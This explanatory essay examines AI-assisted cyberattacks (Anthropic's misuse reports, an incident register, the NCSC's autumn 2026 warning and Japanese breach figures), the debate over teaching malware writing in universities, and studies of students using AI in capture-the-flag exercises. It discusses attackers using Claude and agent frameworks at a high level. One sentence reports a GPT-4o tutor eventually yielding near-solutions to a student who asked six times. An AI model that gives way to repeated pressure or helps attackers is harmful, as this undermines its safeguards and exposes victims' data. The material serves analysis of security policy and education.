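The attacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex also left a detailed record. Ahmed (2026) observes in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* that AI reduces the skill needed for hacking but won't hide all of a person's mistakes. Records like this one and the Cisco Talos logs probably overrepresent careless attackers.

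Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. One of its examples is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who worked alone. In spring 2026, the hacktivist used Claude against 42 targets, including political parties, media outlets and think-tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included party donor records and student applications, some of them from minors. The hacktivist then built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

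No other case here shows one person doing so much harm to individuals' privacy. This case is weaker evidence about skill, because Anthropic mostly describes what the hacktivist built rather than what they knew beforehand. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software and wrote their own tools with Claude's help. Either a beginner with a very good agent or an experienced programmer who had never attacked anyone might manage that.

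Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. High uplift therefore doesn't show that an attacker had little skill. An expert who could attack five victims without AI and fifty with it would also have a great deal of uplift. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common attackers with little skill are.

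Youth was a poor sign of inexperience in another group in the report, a Chinese-speaking espionage operation. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company.

### A register of 289 cases

Individual cases can't show whether such attacks are becoming more common. The public register *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is meant to list every publicly reported cyberattack since January 2023 in which the attacker is known or credibly suspected to have used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries.

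| Year | Entries | Entries in which AI reportedly did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | not given |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The register grades each case by the evidence that the attacker used AI. In the 146 "confirmed" cases, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that the attacker used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security company or agency has inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. In the other 33, rated "suspected", the evidence is thin or second-hand.

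These grades don't measure skill. The UK ransomware seller is a confirmed case, so we can be fairly sure the seller used Claude, but we can't tell from the grade whether they needed it. The Rakuten Mobile and Kaikatsu Club cases are only suspected. Hayashi isn't listed in the entries for 2023 or 2024, presumably because he never attacked anyone.

The register also covers much more than malware. All five 2023 entries involve faked voices or video, and five of the 2024 entries concern groups with names like Forest Blizzard and Salmon Typhoon, which AI companies and security firms use for state-backed hackers.

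Its maintainers warn that they count published reports, which is not the same as counting attacks. For an attack to become an entry, someone has to notice it, recognise the use of AI and publish an account:

*entries = AI-assisted attacks × share recognised as AI-assisted × share of those published*

The register can grow faster even if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose there were 2,000 AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and another 2,000 in 2026. If investigators recognised 20% of them in 2025 and published 20% of those, the register would gain 80 entries. If the shares rose to 30% and 29.5% in 2026, it would gain 177. These shares are invented, but both probably did rise, since AI companies now publish regular reports on misuse and security companies know what to look for.

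The count can also be too low. Many attacks never become public, and an operation counts as one entry no matter how many organisations it hits. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, so in most cases there is little to check the original account against.

AI did some of the attack itself in 16% of cases in 2025 and 45% in 2026. This change in share is more informative than the total number of cases, because more publicity overall would add cases of both kinds without necessarily changing the proportion. But publishers may prefer dramatic stories about autonomous AI, which would inflate the 2026 figure.

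### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns software that directs AI agents through an attack. Developers originally made this software for red teams. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers now work faster, at larger scale, more persistently and at lower cost, largely because they can combine this widely available software with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to AI models.

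The NCSC said that attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already use. It listed the agents' advantages as speed, low cost, thoroughness and quick learning from failure. It thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The timing of the increase is slightly puzzling. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that there had not yet been a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, Martin (2026) still reported no corresponding rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase to September.

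Reports may have taken time to arrive. Attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total hardly changed. The new software is also easy for defenders to detect, so some of the rise may reflect better recognition. The NCSC's statement, as Martin reports it, contains no figures that would help to choose between these explanations.

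*Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, reports that companies notified Japan's privacy regulator of 2,094 breaches between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Monthly reports stayed below 200 until June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. Companies reported 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, roughly five times September's daily rate.

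A jump of that size is unlikely to be random variation, but it is harder to attribute to AI. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but gives no number. The regulator's figures come from companies, which must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it and may not know how the attacker worked.

The number of reports can also rise much faster than the number of attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can expose the data of many client companies. Suppose attackers hit 230 companies directly and three cloud providers with 200 clients each. If the 230 companies and every client each filed a report, the regulator would receive at least 830 reports about 233 attacks.

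Some evidence suggests a shift towards suppliers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story, describes an MM Research Institute survey that found fewer than 10 breaches a month at business cloud providers until the summer but 52 in November, out of 237 breaches overall. An attack on one provider on 13 November affected about 2,200 companies. That attack came too late to explain the October figures, but it shows that a count of reports could be very misleading when one attack affects so many companies.

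News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* proposes another explanation, that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for hackers who couldn't read Japanese. If AI has removed that obstacle, experienced foreign criminals may have started targeting Japan. Japan would then face more attackers even if the number worldwide hadn't grown.

### More attackers, or faster ones

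A fivefold rise in attacks could mean five times as many attackers, or the same attackers each making five times as many attacks. Only an increase in the number of attackers would show that AI had lowered the barrier to entry.

Much of the evidence concerns people who were already skilled. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, linked the growing risk to AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". In Anthropic's 2025 report, a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, but had given it written instructions on their preferred methods. Its 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts, who seriously compromised some victims within two to three hours of first gaining access.

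The sources support the two explanations to different degrees:

| Source | Which it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, November 2026 | Mainly faster attackers | It stresses speed and cost, and says the tools offer typical attackers nothing new |
| *Double Trouble* | Neither | It counts companies' reports and has no data on attackers |
| News On Japan | More attackers in Japan | Foreign hackers no longer need to read Japanese |
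| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Neither | It doesn't separate newcomers from experienced attackers |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Both, but faster attackers more strongly | It says AI lowers the skill needed, but its cases document speed and scale better than prior skill |
| Faisal, on SOCRadar's findings | More attackers | An apparent novice attacked over 50 organisations, though this is one case |
| Hiru News, on Bandai Channel | Faster attackers | The suspect could already program and wanted his code to run more quickly |

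Falling costs could help both experienced criminals and newcomers. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for $50, less than 50 cents each. Anthropic argues that lower costs make it worthwhile to pursue targets that attackers once ignored. An experienced criminal would then attack more of these targets, and a newcomer could fail on most of them and still get into a few.

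Counting first-time offenders would help separate the two effects, but they will take a while to appear in police figures. Police arrested Hayashi for creating malware about 14 months after he wrote it, and made the Bandai Channel arrest about eight months after the attack. At that pace, most people arrested for the attacks of autumn 2026 won't appear in the figures until the middle of 2027 or later.

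## The Calgary virus-writing course and the dispute over teaching malware

Universities have long had to decide how much to teach students about attacking computers. In May 2003 the University of Calgary in Canada announced a course in which students would write viruses, and much of the antivirus industry condemned it.

### The course and its critics

John Aycock, a computer scientist at Calgary, devised and taught the course, Computer Viruses and Malware. Students would learn the relevant law and ethics, take existing malware apart and write some themselves. IT World Canada reported that the university expected sixteen students, and that anyone who broke the laboratory rules would fail the course. *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (Gaudin, 2003) reported that only Calgary's own fourth-year computer science students could enrol, although people at universities as far away as Hong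 Kong had asked about it.

Aycock thought that a professional who wants to stop viruses should be able to write one. The antivirus trade magazine Virus Bulletin quoted this view but, in *School without thought* (2003), called the course an extreme case of barking up the wrong tree.

Two closely linked associations of antivirus professionals also condemned the course. According to eWeek, they argued that there were already enough viruses to dissect, and that students could learn enough from a safe program that shows how an infection gets in but cannot reproduce. Most of the associations' members managed security for large numbers of users and did not sell antivirus products, so commercial interest doesn't explain the objection very well.

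Sophos and Trend Micro said they would not hire anyone who had taken the Calgary course, and Sophos's chief executive, Jan Hruska, told virus writers, "You are of no use to us." His colleague Graham Cluley told Times Higher Education that none of the Sophos employees who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a virus.

Sophos argued that the course was both unnecessary and dangerous. It pointed out that 80,000 viruses already existed, which supports the first argument but weakens the second. A few more viruses in a locked room would add very little to the danger from the 80,000 in circulation, unless one escaped and was unusually effective.

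The university refused to drop the course. Its spokesman, Dan Seneker, said that a student of nuclear physics could misuse that knowledge too, and that nobody would spend $40,000 and wait until the final year of a degree just to learn to write viruses. He added that anyone who wanted to turn bad would find another way. Keith Rhodes, chief technologist at the US government's audit office, told Gaudin that teaching people to attack as a defensive measure was good, but only if they also learned when not to attack.

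The industry was friendlier two years later. Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) reported that Aycock's students would now also learn to write spam and spyware. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the head of SurfControl, a web-filtering company, saying he would rather hire an engineer who had already learned about them. SurfControl is a different company from Sophos, so his comment doesn't show that the original critics had changed their minds.

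### How Calgary ran its laboratory

*Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the precautions in detail. Aycock and Ken Barker, who headed his department, observed that no technical barrier can stop a student who does the work somewhere else, so they added four other kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Legal | About a tenth of the course on malware law, and a contract that every student had to sign |
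| Ethical | About another tenth of the course on ethics, with a written assignment |
| Social | Students worked in pairs, and a machine unlocked only after both had logged in |
| Behavioural | Nobody could bring in a phone or storage device, or take code or printouts out |
| Technical | Sealed machines with no outside network, a door alarm, cameras, and viruses confined to a simulated computer |

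Students had lessons on law and ethics before they got access to the laboratory. The contract covered both the code they wrote and the code Aycock gave them. They had time to show it to a lawyer, and those who didn't want to sign could move to another course without penalty. Any malicious or self-spreading code they wrote had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from working on machines other than the laboratory's or after December 2003.

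Aycock and Barker based the first version of the rules on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. They had planned to let students bring in storage devices as long as the devices never left, but dropped the idea after reviewers objected. Aycock took off his own phone at the door, where students could see him. When the course ended, staff wiped the machines' drives.

The pairing rule is the cleverest of these measures, because a student who wanted to misuse the laboratory needed a willing partner. Suppose each student has a 2% chance of being willing. The chance that at least one of sixteen students is willing is

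*1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%*

If chance decides the pairs, each pair has a 0.04% probability of containing two such students, and the probability of at least one such pair among eight is

*1 − (1 − 0.02²)^8 ≈ 0.3%*

That is a reduction of almost 99%, but the figure is too optimistic if students choose their own partners, since friends may well have similar attitudes to rules. It also covers only what happens inside the room.

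In 2003 Barker told Times Higher Education that the university would vet students and have staff in the laboratory. The 2004 paper describes no vetting. The laboratory's cameras recorded images, but nobody watched them live, and staff stopped by several times a week. Even so, these precautions went far beyond those recommended in earlier descriptions of malware laboratories. Aycock and Barker cite one author who only told readers to be careful.

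They also admit that they had no emergency contacts in the antivirus industry, so if malware had escaped, they could only have investigated afterwards. Nor had they measured whether the nontechnical safeguards worked. The most important limit, though, is that the laboratory could confine only the code. A student who had learned to write a virus still knew how in January 2004, when the only remaining safeguards were the contract and any lasting effect of the ethics lessons.

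### Ledin's case for teaching malware

George Ledin, a professor at Sonoma State University in California, became the best-known advocate of such courses. In January 2005 he wrote a column, *Not Teaching Viruses and Worms Is Harmful*, for Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. He complained that security courses concentrated on cryptography and seldom showed students virus code, let alone asked them to write any. Cryptography had once been taboo too, but universities now taught it routinely.

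Ledin saw three barriers to teaching malware. People thought the subject too dangerous, although biology and chemistry students handle hazardous material under supervision. Teachers feared they would be responsible for whatever their students did. Most professors had also never studied a virus themselves. He thought a course needed a strong ethical component and a review of cases and laws, but that students also had to write malware because "reading a book is not enough".

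Ledin taught his own course in spring 2007. The security writer Bruce Schneier praised it and reported in *Teaching Viruses and Worms* (2007) that no new malware got out, but also that no student wrote a virus as a class project. The lack of escapes is therefore evidence about the safety of teaching the subject, but hardly any about the safety of having students write viruses. According to Datamation, the classes that brought Ledin national attention in 2008 put more emphasis on creating malware, including Trojan horses and keystroke loggers.

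In February 2011 he went further in Communications of the ACM, arguing that computer science students should graduate with "malware literacy", which is less than expertise but more than the public knows. He also argued that the malware problem remained unsolved because nobody had a theory of malware comparable to those for sorting or databases. Students would read a large sample of historic malware, work out general principles and test them by writing variants. Eventually they would invent malware that nobody had tried, to foresee what attackers might do next.

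Ledin pointed out that malware had become much worse since his first column, and that universities were still not teaching it. The lack of teaching may not have made malware worse. He attributes the change to organised gangs, some with government support, and it is hard to see how a few hundred better-educated graduates would have held them back. His argument for literacy doesn't depend on such a causal link, because a graduate who will maintain a hospital's network benefits from knowing how malware works, whether or not that knowledge reduces malware worldwide.

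The final stage of the plan, in which students try to invent a new kind of attack, is the hardest to defend because a class that succeeded would create a new danger. The work of reading old malware and writing small variations on it exposes students to dangers that already exist.

### Whether students have to write it

The most useful criticism comes from Richard Ford and William Allen, who ran a malware course at the Florida Institute of Technology in which students had to sign a statement that they would not write malware. In *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008), they ask whether writing malware is an effective and ethical way to learn, and whether another method works as well.

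They reject as nonsense the idea that people must have done something to be able to prevent it. They argue that a defender needs to understand viruses, and that writing one mainly shows how easy it is. But they concede that students learn better when they are excited, and that feeling they are getting restricted knowledge can excite them, so they expect writing live malware to have some educational benefit.

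They weigh that benefit against the risk of accidental infection, which isolation reduces but cannot remove, and the risk of making virus writers look like folk heroes. They give less weight to the concern that writing one virus makes the next one easier for a student, because any good course in low-level programming teaches the same underlying skills.

Ford and Allen's own students used harmless programs instead. A student can, for example, write a program that hides something from the operating system but doesn't spread or do damage, or simulate an outbreak to compare defences. They report good exam results and no known incidents. They conclude that the difficulties of creating malware in class outweigh its likely benefits, though they call the controversy a storm in a teacup.

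This seems the best position on the evidence of the time, but there was very little of it. Ford and Allen knew of no study that had tried to measure how well any method of teaching malware worked, and their exam results came from their own course, with no virus-writing class for comparison. A teacher could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning half a class to write a virus in a sealed laboratory and the other half to write harmless demonstrations, then testing everyone on malware they had never seen. If both halves did equally well, the extra risk of having students write viruses would be hard to justify.

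Industry critics replied to Ledin in a similar way. In an InternetNews.com article that Datamation republished, Randy Abrams of the security company ESET argued that time spent writing a virus is worthless, because any student past the first few courses should be able to write one. If so, the exercise teaches little to either a future defender or a future criminal, which weakens the case for condemning it. Joe Telafici of McAfee, another security company, made the better point that class time is limited. He would rather students learned why people fall for deception, or how an intruder gains greater control over a system.

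In *Let's Teach Malware When It's Ready*, Mark Guzdial, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts malware as a subject but not as a compulsory one. He doubts that undergraduates will produce a theory that has eluded the experts. He agrees that professional software developers should know about malware, but notes that people with computer science degrees also become doctors, lawyers and politicians, who can manage with a cursory understanding of it.

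Guzdial's objection applies to Ledin's plan for the standard curriculum but barely to Calgary, where the course was optional for final-year students. Making a malware course optional also creates a safety risk that he doesn't discuss. An optional course is likely to have a higher proportion of students with a particular interest in malware than a compulsory one, and a few of them may be interested for the wrong reasons.

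### Medicine, chemistry and burglary

Both sides argued largely by analogy, and most of the analogies support less than their authors wanted.

Ledin's favourite comparison was with medicine. In 2011 he recalled that a ban on dissecting corpses had held medicine back for centuries. But dissecting a corpse is much more like taking apart an existing virus than writing a new one, and the antivirus industry already supported taking viruses apart. His 2005 comparison with surgery supports his case better, because surgeons have to practise operating. It fits penetration testers, whose job is to break into systems with permission, better than it fits antivirus analysts, who never have to release a virus at work.

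He also wrote that doctors and pharmacists know how to inflict pain and death, and that society still benefits because nearly all of them are responsible. This is a good answer to the objection that a single bad graduate would discredit a course. However, a doctor usually has to be in the same place as a patient to harm them, and has a licence to lose, while one computing graduate can harm thousands of strangers in other countries, so even a very small share of "black sheep" matters more in computing.

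Critics compared malware to weapons, and one industry analyst likened the course to handing out the recipe for an atomic bomb. The comparison fails because a bomb-maker also needs rare materials, which governments can guard, while a virus consists entirely of information. A recipe for a virus is therefore more complete than a recipe for a bomb, which supports the critics. But anyone can copy it for almost nothing, so a university that withholds it keeps it from very few people. Ledin thought ordinary diseases such as measles were a fairer comparison, because most malware is a common and costly nuisance.

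Other opponents said nobody teaches burglary to protect houses. Rhodes replied that some people do hire a professional to break in, because a professional notices what a thief would. This is probably the closest analogy, and it suggests a middle position, since homeowners want a few specialists who can pick locks and want to know who they are.

### Whether criminals need the course

"The virus writers don't need me," Ledin told InternetNews.com, "they are not going to take my course." Doug Dagworthy, a software manager, had defended Calgary similarly in eWeek, saying that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed.

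This claim was probably right about committed criminals even in 2003, and toolkits, rented malware and language models have since made it more so. A criminal forum is also quicker, cheaper and more private than a degree course that records every entry to the laboratory.

But the argument applies only to people who had decided to misuse the skill before they enrolled. A course may also affect students who sign up in good faith, enjoy their new skill and then try it on a flatmate or on the university's network. The cost of a degree doesn't deter these students, because they are paying for one anyway. Ford and Allen recognised that students might be tempted to experiment without malicious intent. We can't infer how many would do so from the fact that criminals can learn elsewhere.

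### What students did after attack classes

The best-known evidence on misuse comes from United Arab Emirates University, where Zouheir Trabelsi taught students to carry out attacks that intercept or block traffic on a local network. Trabelsi (2011) reports in *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* that students' performance improved overall. But each time a class practised the attacks in an isolated laboratory, malicious traffic from students' laptops on the real university network rose considerably.

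Coincidence might explain one increase in attack traffic after a class, but not an increase every time. The finding also shows a gap in Calgary's approach of isolating the laboratory. Trabelsi's laboratory was isolated too, and the isolation presumably worked, but students used the technique they had learned there on their own machines.

In *Using network packet generators and snort rules*, Trabelsi and Alketbi (2013) taught four other attacks that overload a network, and again found both a significant improvement among students and an ethical concern. In *Ethical hacking in information security curricula*, Trabelsi and McCoey (2016) combined network logs with a survey of students. They concluded that there is "potentially a high risk" that students will behave inappropriately and illegally after acquiring these skills.

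Their abstract doesn't quantify that risk. It doesn't give the number of students or the share who misused what they had learned, and it mentions no comparison group. The 2011 study measured the number of malicious packets (small units of network traffic), and the share can't be calculated from that number. An automated tool can send a great many packets in a few minutes, so one student or half the class may have caused a large rise. Some of the traffic may have been accidental, if a student reconnected to the university network with a tool still running.

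A comparison group would show how much of the misuse was due to practising attacks. With invented numbers, suppose that 5% of students' laptops send attack traffic in the week before a practical class and 25% in the week after it. In a parallel class that only hears a lecture about the attack, the share rises from 5% to 15%. The effect of the practical exercise is then

*(25% − 5%) − (15% − 5%) = 10 percentage points*

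Half of the apparent effect would have occurred without any practice. This matters because a university that cancels its attack laboratory will probably still give the lecture.

Trabelsi and McCoey nevertheless recommend teaching both attack and defence in practical classes, alongside lectures. They think offensive skills are becoming a necessary part of training good security professionals, and they propose steps to reduce misuse and the university's liability. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, a chapter by Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang, repeats the warning about misuse in very similar words. It also relies on student logs and surveys, which may be the same ones Trabelsi and McCoey used, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

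The recommendation is consistent with the finding if most of the misuse was minor. A student who briefly disrupts a dormitory network inconveniences a few dozen people, and a reprimand may stop it. Interception is more serious because it can expose other people's private messages or passwords. Weighing the benefits against the harm would require knowing which of these the students were doing.

A Finnish study is more reassuring but used a much weaker test. In *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, Hynninen (2023) analysed 110 written reflections from four years of an introductory course at a polytechnic. Most of the exercises were offensive, including creating a phishing site and ransomware. Three-quarters of the reflections (82) described defensive skills or knowledge, and about half (54) described offensive ones. Hynninen classed only four as describing a practical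 hacking skill in a way that left the ethics unclear.

These students were writing for their teacher, who could give them credit for the reflection in place of a laboratory assignment, and few people would admit to a break-in in such an essay. The study usefully shows that most students knew how they were supposed to talk about hacking, but network logs are much better evidence of what students do. Hynninen also describes claims that such teaching creates cybercriminals as mostly anecdotal. That is fair about careers in crime, but the Emirati logs are more than anecdotal evidence of misuse on campus.

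Calgary's good record doesn't settle the matter either. Ford and Allen wrote in 2008 that Aycock's classes and students appeared to have caused no immediate damage. If sixteen students took the first course and none of them misused it, the true rate of misuse could still be fairly high. The highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no cases among sixteen students is

*1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%*

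After ten such classes without a case, the limit would fall to about 2%. Even that limit holds only if somebody would have noticed every case, and Calgary had no way to monitor what its graduates did at home.

### Germany's law on hacking tools

Ledin's question of whether teaching might count as aiding and abetting became practical in Germany in August 2007, when section 202c of the criminal code took effect. It sets a penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine for preparing certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or passing on programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an act". The crimes include breaking through security to reach someone else's data and intercepting private transmissions. Germany introduced the section partly to carry out a Council of Europe convention on cybercrime, which covers programs designed primarily for crime and exempts authorised testing.

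The wording alarmed security professionals because a program seldom has just one purpose. A scanner that finds weaknesses in a network can help both the network's administrator and an attacker. The upper house of parliament asked whether the draft protected well-meaning users of such tools. The government replied that it did, and that making or acquiring a program for training in the security industry was not preparation for a crime. Parliament passed the text unchanged.

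Three people, one of them a university teacher, then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's 2009 decision, *2 BvR 2233/07*, describes him as a professor of computing at a technical university of applied sciences in Berlin. He gave students security analysis tools in class or let them download the tools from his website, where outsiders could get them too. He warned students not to use the tools on other people's computers, but he assumed that a small share did so anyway and had heard reports of it. He responded by reminding them of the law and demanding that they stop.

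The professor believed this knowledge made him liable. He thought he had to either leave out material he had a duty to teach or risk prosecution. The other complainants were a manager at a company that tested clients' security and a private user of the Linux operating system.

On 18 May 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints. It ruled them inadmissible because the section did not cover what the three people had described and so did not directly affect them. The court did not rule that the section was constitutional, but it had to interpret the section to reach its decision, and it did so narrowly.

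The section covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing one of the listed crimes. That intention must also be visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. Being suitable for crime, even especially suitable, is not enough. The section therefore excludes dual-use tools, and the professor had described only such tools.

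The security manager's case was harder because his company also used malware from dubious internet forums, which criminals had probably written to commit crimes. The court said the company could still obtain such programs and share them internally, because it used them only on systems whose owners had agreed. It advised the company to keep thorough records of its procedures and clients' consent.

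The court added a warning that matters to teachers. A person with lawful aims can still commit the offence by letting criminal malware reach people who may not be trustworthy, if that person expects some of them to misuse it and accepts this. The court's example is posting the malware freely on the internet. Prosecutors would need concrete evidence that the person accepted the misuse, because carelessness alone is not enough.

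The court expressly left open whether the Berlin professor had accepted his students' misuse, because his tools were lawful anyway. If he had been handing out criminal malware, the answer might have decided whether he was guilty. A teacher who uses real samples and hears that students have misused them is therefore in a weaker position than one who has heard nothing, which gives teachers an unfortunate reason not to ask.

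The court's reading also means that, under German law, the teaching method the antivirus industry considered safer in the Calgary dispute may need more care than having students write viruses. The industry wanted students to study existing viruses. Criminals wrote many of these to commit crimes, so the section can apply to them. It probably doesn't apply at all to a virus that a student writes as coursework, because the student has no criminal intention.

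Calgary's precautions would have helped with either method. Restricted enrolment, signed contracts and a ban on taking code out of the room limit who gets the malware and leave records showing that the teacher tried to prevent misuse. AI companies now similarly check users' identity and purpose before relaxing a model's restrictions.

Uncertainty remained in universities and security companies after the decision, according to a January 2013 draft text for an inquiry commission of the Bundestag (2013), the German parliament. The draft recommended studying how the revised computer crime provisions affected the search for security flaws, and making their wording more precise if necessary.

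## AI in security courses and hacking competitions

Handing in a working virus in the Calgary course showed that a student could write one, but completing an attack exercise with an AI agent may show only that the agent can do the exercise. This is a problem for research on AI in security teaching, most of which counts completed exercises.

To find out what students learned, researchers would have to test them afterwards without AI:

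*effect on learning = unaided score after practising with AI − unaided score after practising without AI*

Three studies from 2026 looked closely at students using AI for hacking exercises, but none included a later test in which nobody had AI. Such a test could show whether AI helped students complete more exercises but learn less. For example, students with AI might complete 90% of their exercises and students without it 60%, while on the later test the first group solves 50% of the problems and the second 60%. AI would then have raised completion by 30 percentage points and lowered learning by 10.

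### What students ask AI to do

Arizona State University gave students an AI tutor in a compulsory third-year security course in spring 2025. Tompkins, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, analysed its use by the 309 of 720 students who agreed to take part and completed a survey at the end. Over 15 weeks, these students sent the tutor 142,526 messages about 396 challenges, which worked like capture-the-flag exercises and made up 80% of the course grade.

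The tutor ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It received the student's latest file and recent commands with each message, but it had no access to solutions and was instructed to guide students rather than do the work for them. Students asked for a full solution in only 3.5% of messages, compared with 23% for help with errors and 15% for how to carry out a particular step. The tutor usually declined to give solutions, though one student repeated the request six times and eventually got enough information to finish.

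Students relied on AI much more heavily in a 2025 competition at CSAW, a student-run security event. The organisers had GPT-5.2 classify 48 conversations between competitors and language models for *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026). It labelled 29 of them (60%) "AI-dependent", meaning that the model led the problem-solving. These 29 conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. In seven others the person and the model reasoned together, and in one the person did the planning. Two human reviewers checked 15 labels and agreed with 12, so the exact shares are uncertain.

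The two sets of figures measure different things, since one counts messages and the other counts whole conversations. The rules also differed. CSAW required competitors to use a language model to help find each flag and gave bonus credit for agents that worked alone, so a competitor who let the model lead was doing roughly what the organisers asked. The 60% figure is therefore poor evidence that students would become dependent on AI in a course that discouraged it.

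### Conversations and completed challenges

Tompkins and colleagues also compared how students talked to the tutor with whether they completed the challenge. The completion rate was 94.6% for conversations of up to three messages, 90.7% for longer "proactive" ones, in which students asked specific questions or checked their own solutions, and 87.5% for longer "reactive" ones, in which they mostly pasted in code and errors and waited for an explanation. The gap between proactive and reactive conversations grew from less than one percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last.

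In eight of the nine modules, the odds of completion were 39% to 73% lower for reactive conversations than for short ones. The completion rate can fall by much less than the odds. For example, if students completed the challenge in 95% of short conversations, odds 73% lower would mean a completion rate of about 84% in reactive ones.

A student who has nearly solved a challenge may need one answer, while a student who is completely stuck keeps asking, so the results don't show that short conversations help students most. Tompkins and colleagues allowed for differences between students and between modules, but not for how stuck a student was, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect. Comparing proactive with reactive conversations is fairer, and those did not differ significantly in any module. The advice to teach students better ways of questioning an AI tutor is sensible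 and easy to follow, but these results give it little support.

Students had mixed views of the tutor. About 56% agreed that it had helped them understand the course's concepts, but most of those who compared it with human teaching assistants rated it worse for this purpose. Over half used it less or stopped using it at some point, most often because it was bad at harder challenges. One student reported switching to ChatGPT's o3 model, although the course rules prohibited other AI tools. The study had no group without a tutor, so we can't tell whether the tutor raised completion.

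### A novice with an agent

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied one undergraduate, who is also one of the two authors. She had never tried a CTF exercise but had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. The study lasted almost a year. She first practised on exercises from one competition with an AI agent, which ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. She then used the agent to try five challenges from another, an Austrian national competition. Schachner and Wachter compared her results with those of 29 survey respondents who had tried challenges from the Austrian competition.

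| Challenge | Student solved it | Student's hours | Respondents' average hours | Student's attempts | Respondents' average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | Yes | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia (easy) | Yes | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | No | 10 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | Yes | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

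She solved four of the five challenges, which is a good result for someone new to hacking. The slowest of her four solves was the challenge meant for beginners, because the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly and she had to rely on basic skills to do a calculation by hand.

The averages are not very reliable. Between four and 18 respondents supplied a result for each challenge, they reported their own times, and about two-thirds had some experience of using AI in their work. Schachner and Wachter did not run significance tests on results from a single person.

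The student said afterwards that she could do beginner-level tasks on her own and that hacking no longer seemed reserved for an elite. Nobody tested whether she could do the tasks alone, and the same amount of practice without AI would probably have taught her a lot too. Her changed view of hacking resembles the "onboarding" effect in the RAND trial, where AI helped novices most with the first questions. She said the main obstacle was not knowing where to start, and an agent removes it by suggesting a first step. She also worried that she would learn little if she followed suggestions without thinking.

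### Strong and weak teams

CSAW's main 2025 competition gave teams ten days to attempt 16 challenges. Of 75 registered teams, 38 took part and 22 solved at least one challenge. The 17 teams that worked step by step with a chatbot or coding assistant solved 2.7 challenges on average. Two teams whose agents worked alone averaged 5.5, and three that combined the two approaches averaged 7.7. Five teams are too few to draw firm conclusions about agents, and people able to build a good agent probably knew more already, as Xi and colleagues acknowledge.

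The training company Hack The Box ran a much larger competition, NeuroGrid, in November 2025. Over three days, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* reports that the AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of the human teams. Among higher-ranked teams, the AI teams had a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger one in speed.

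| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams | AI teams' speed relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.8 times | not given separately |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

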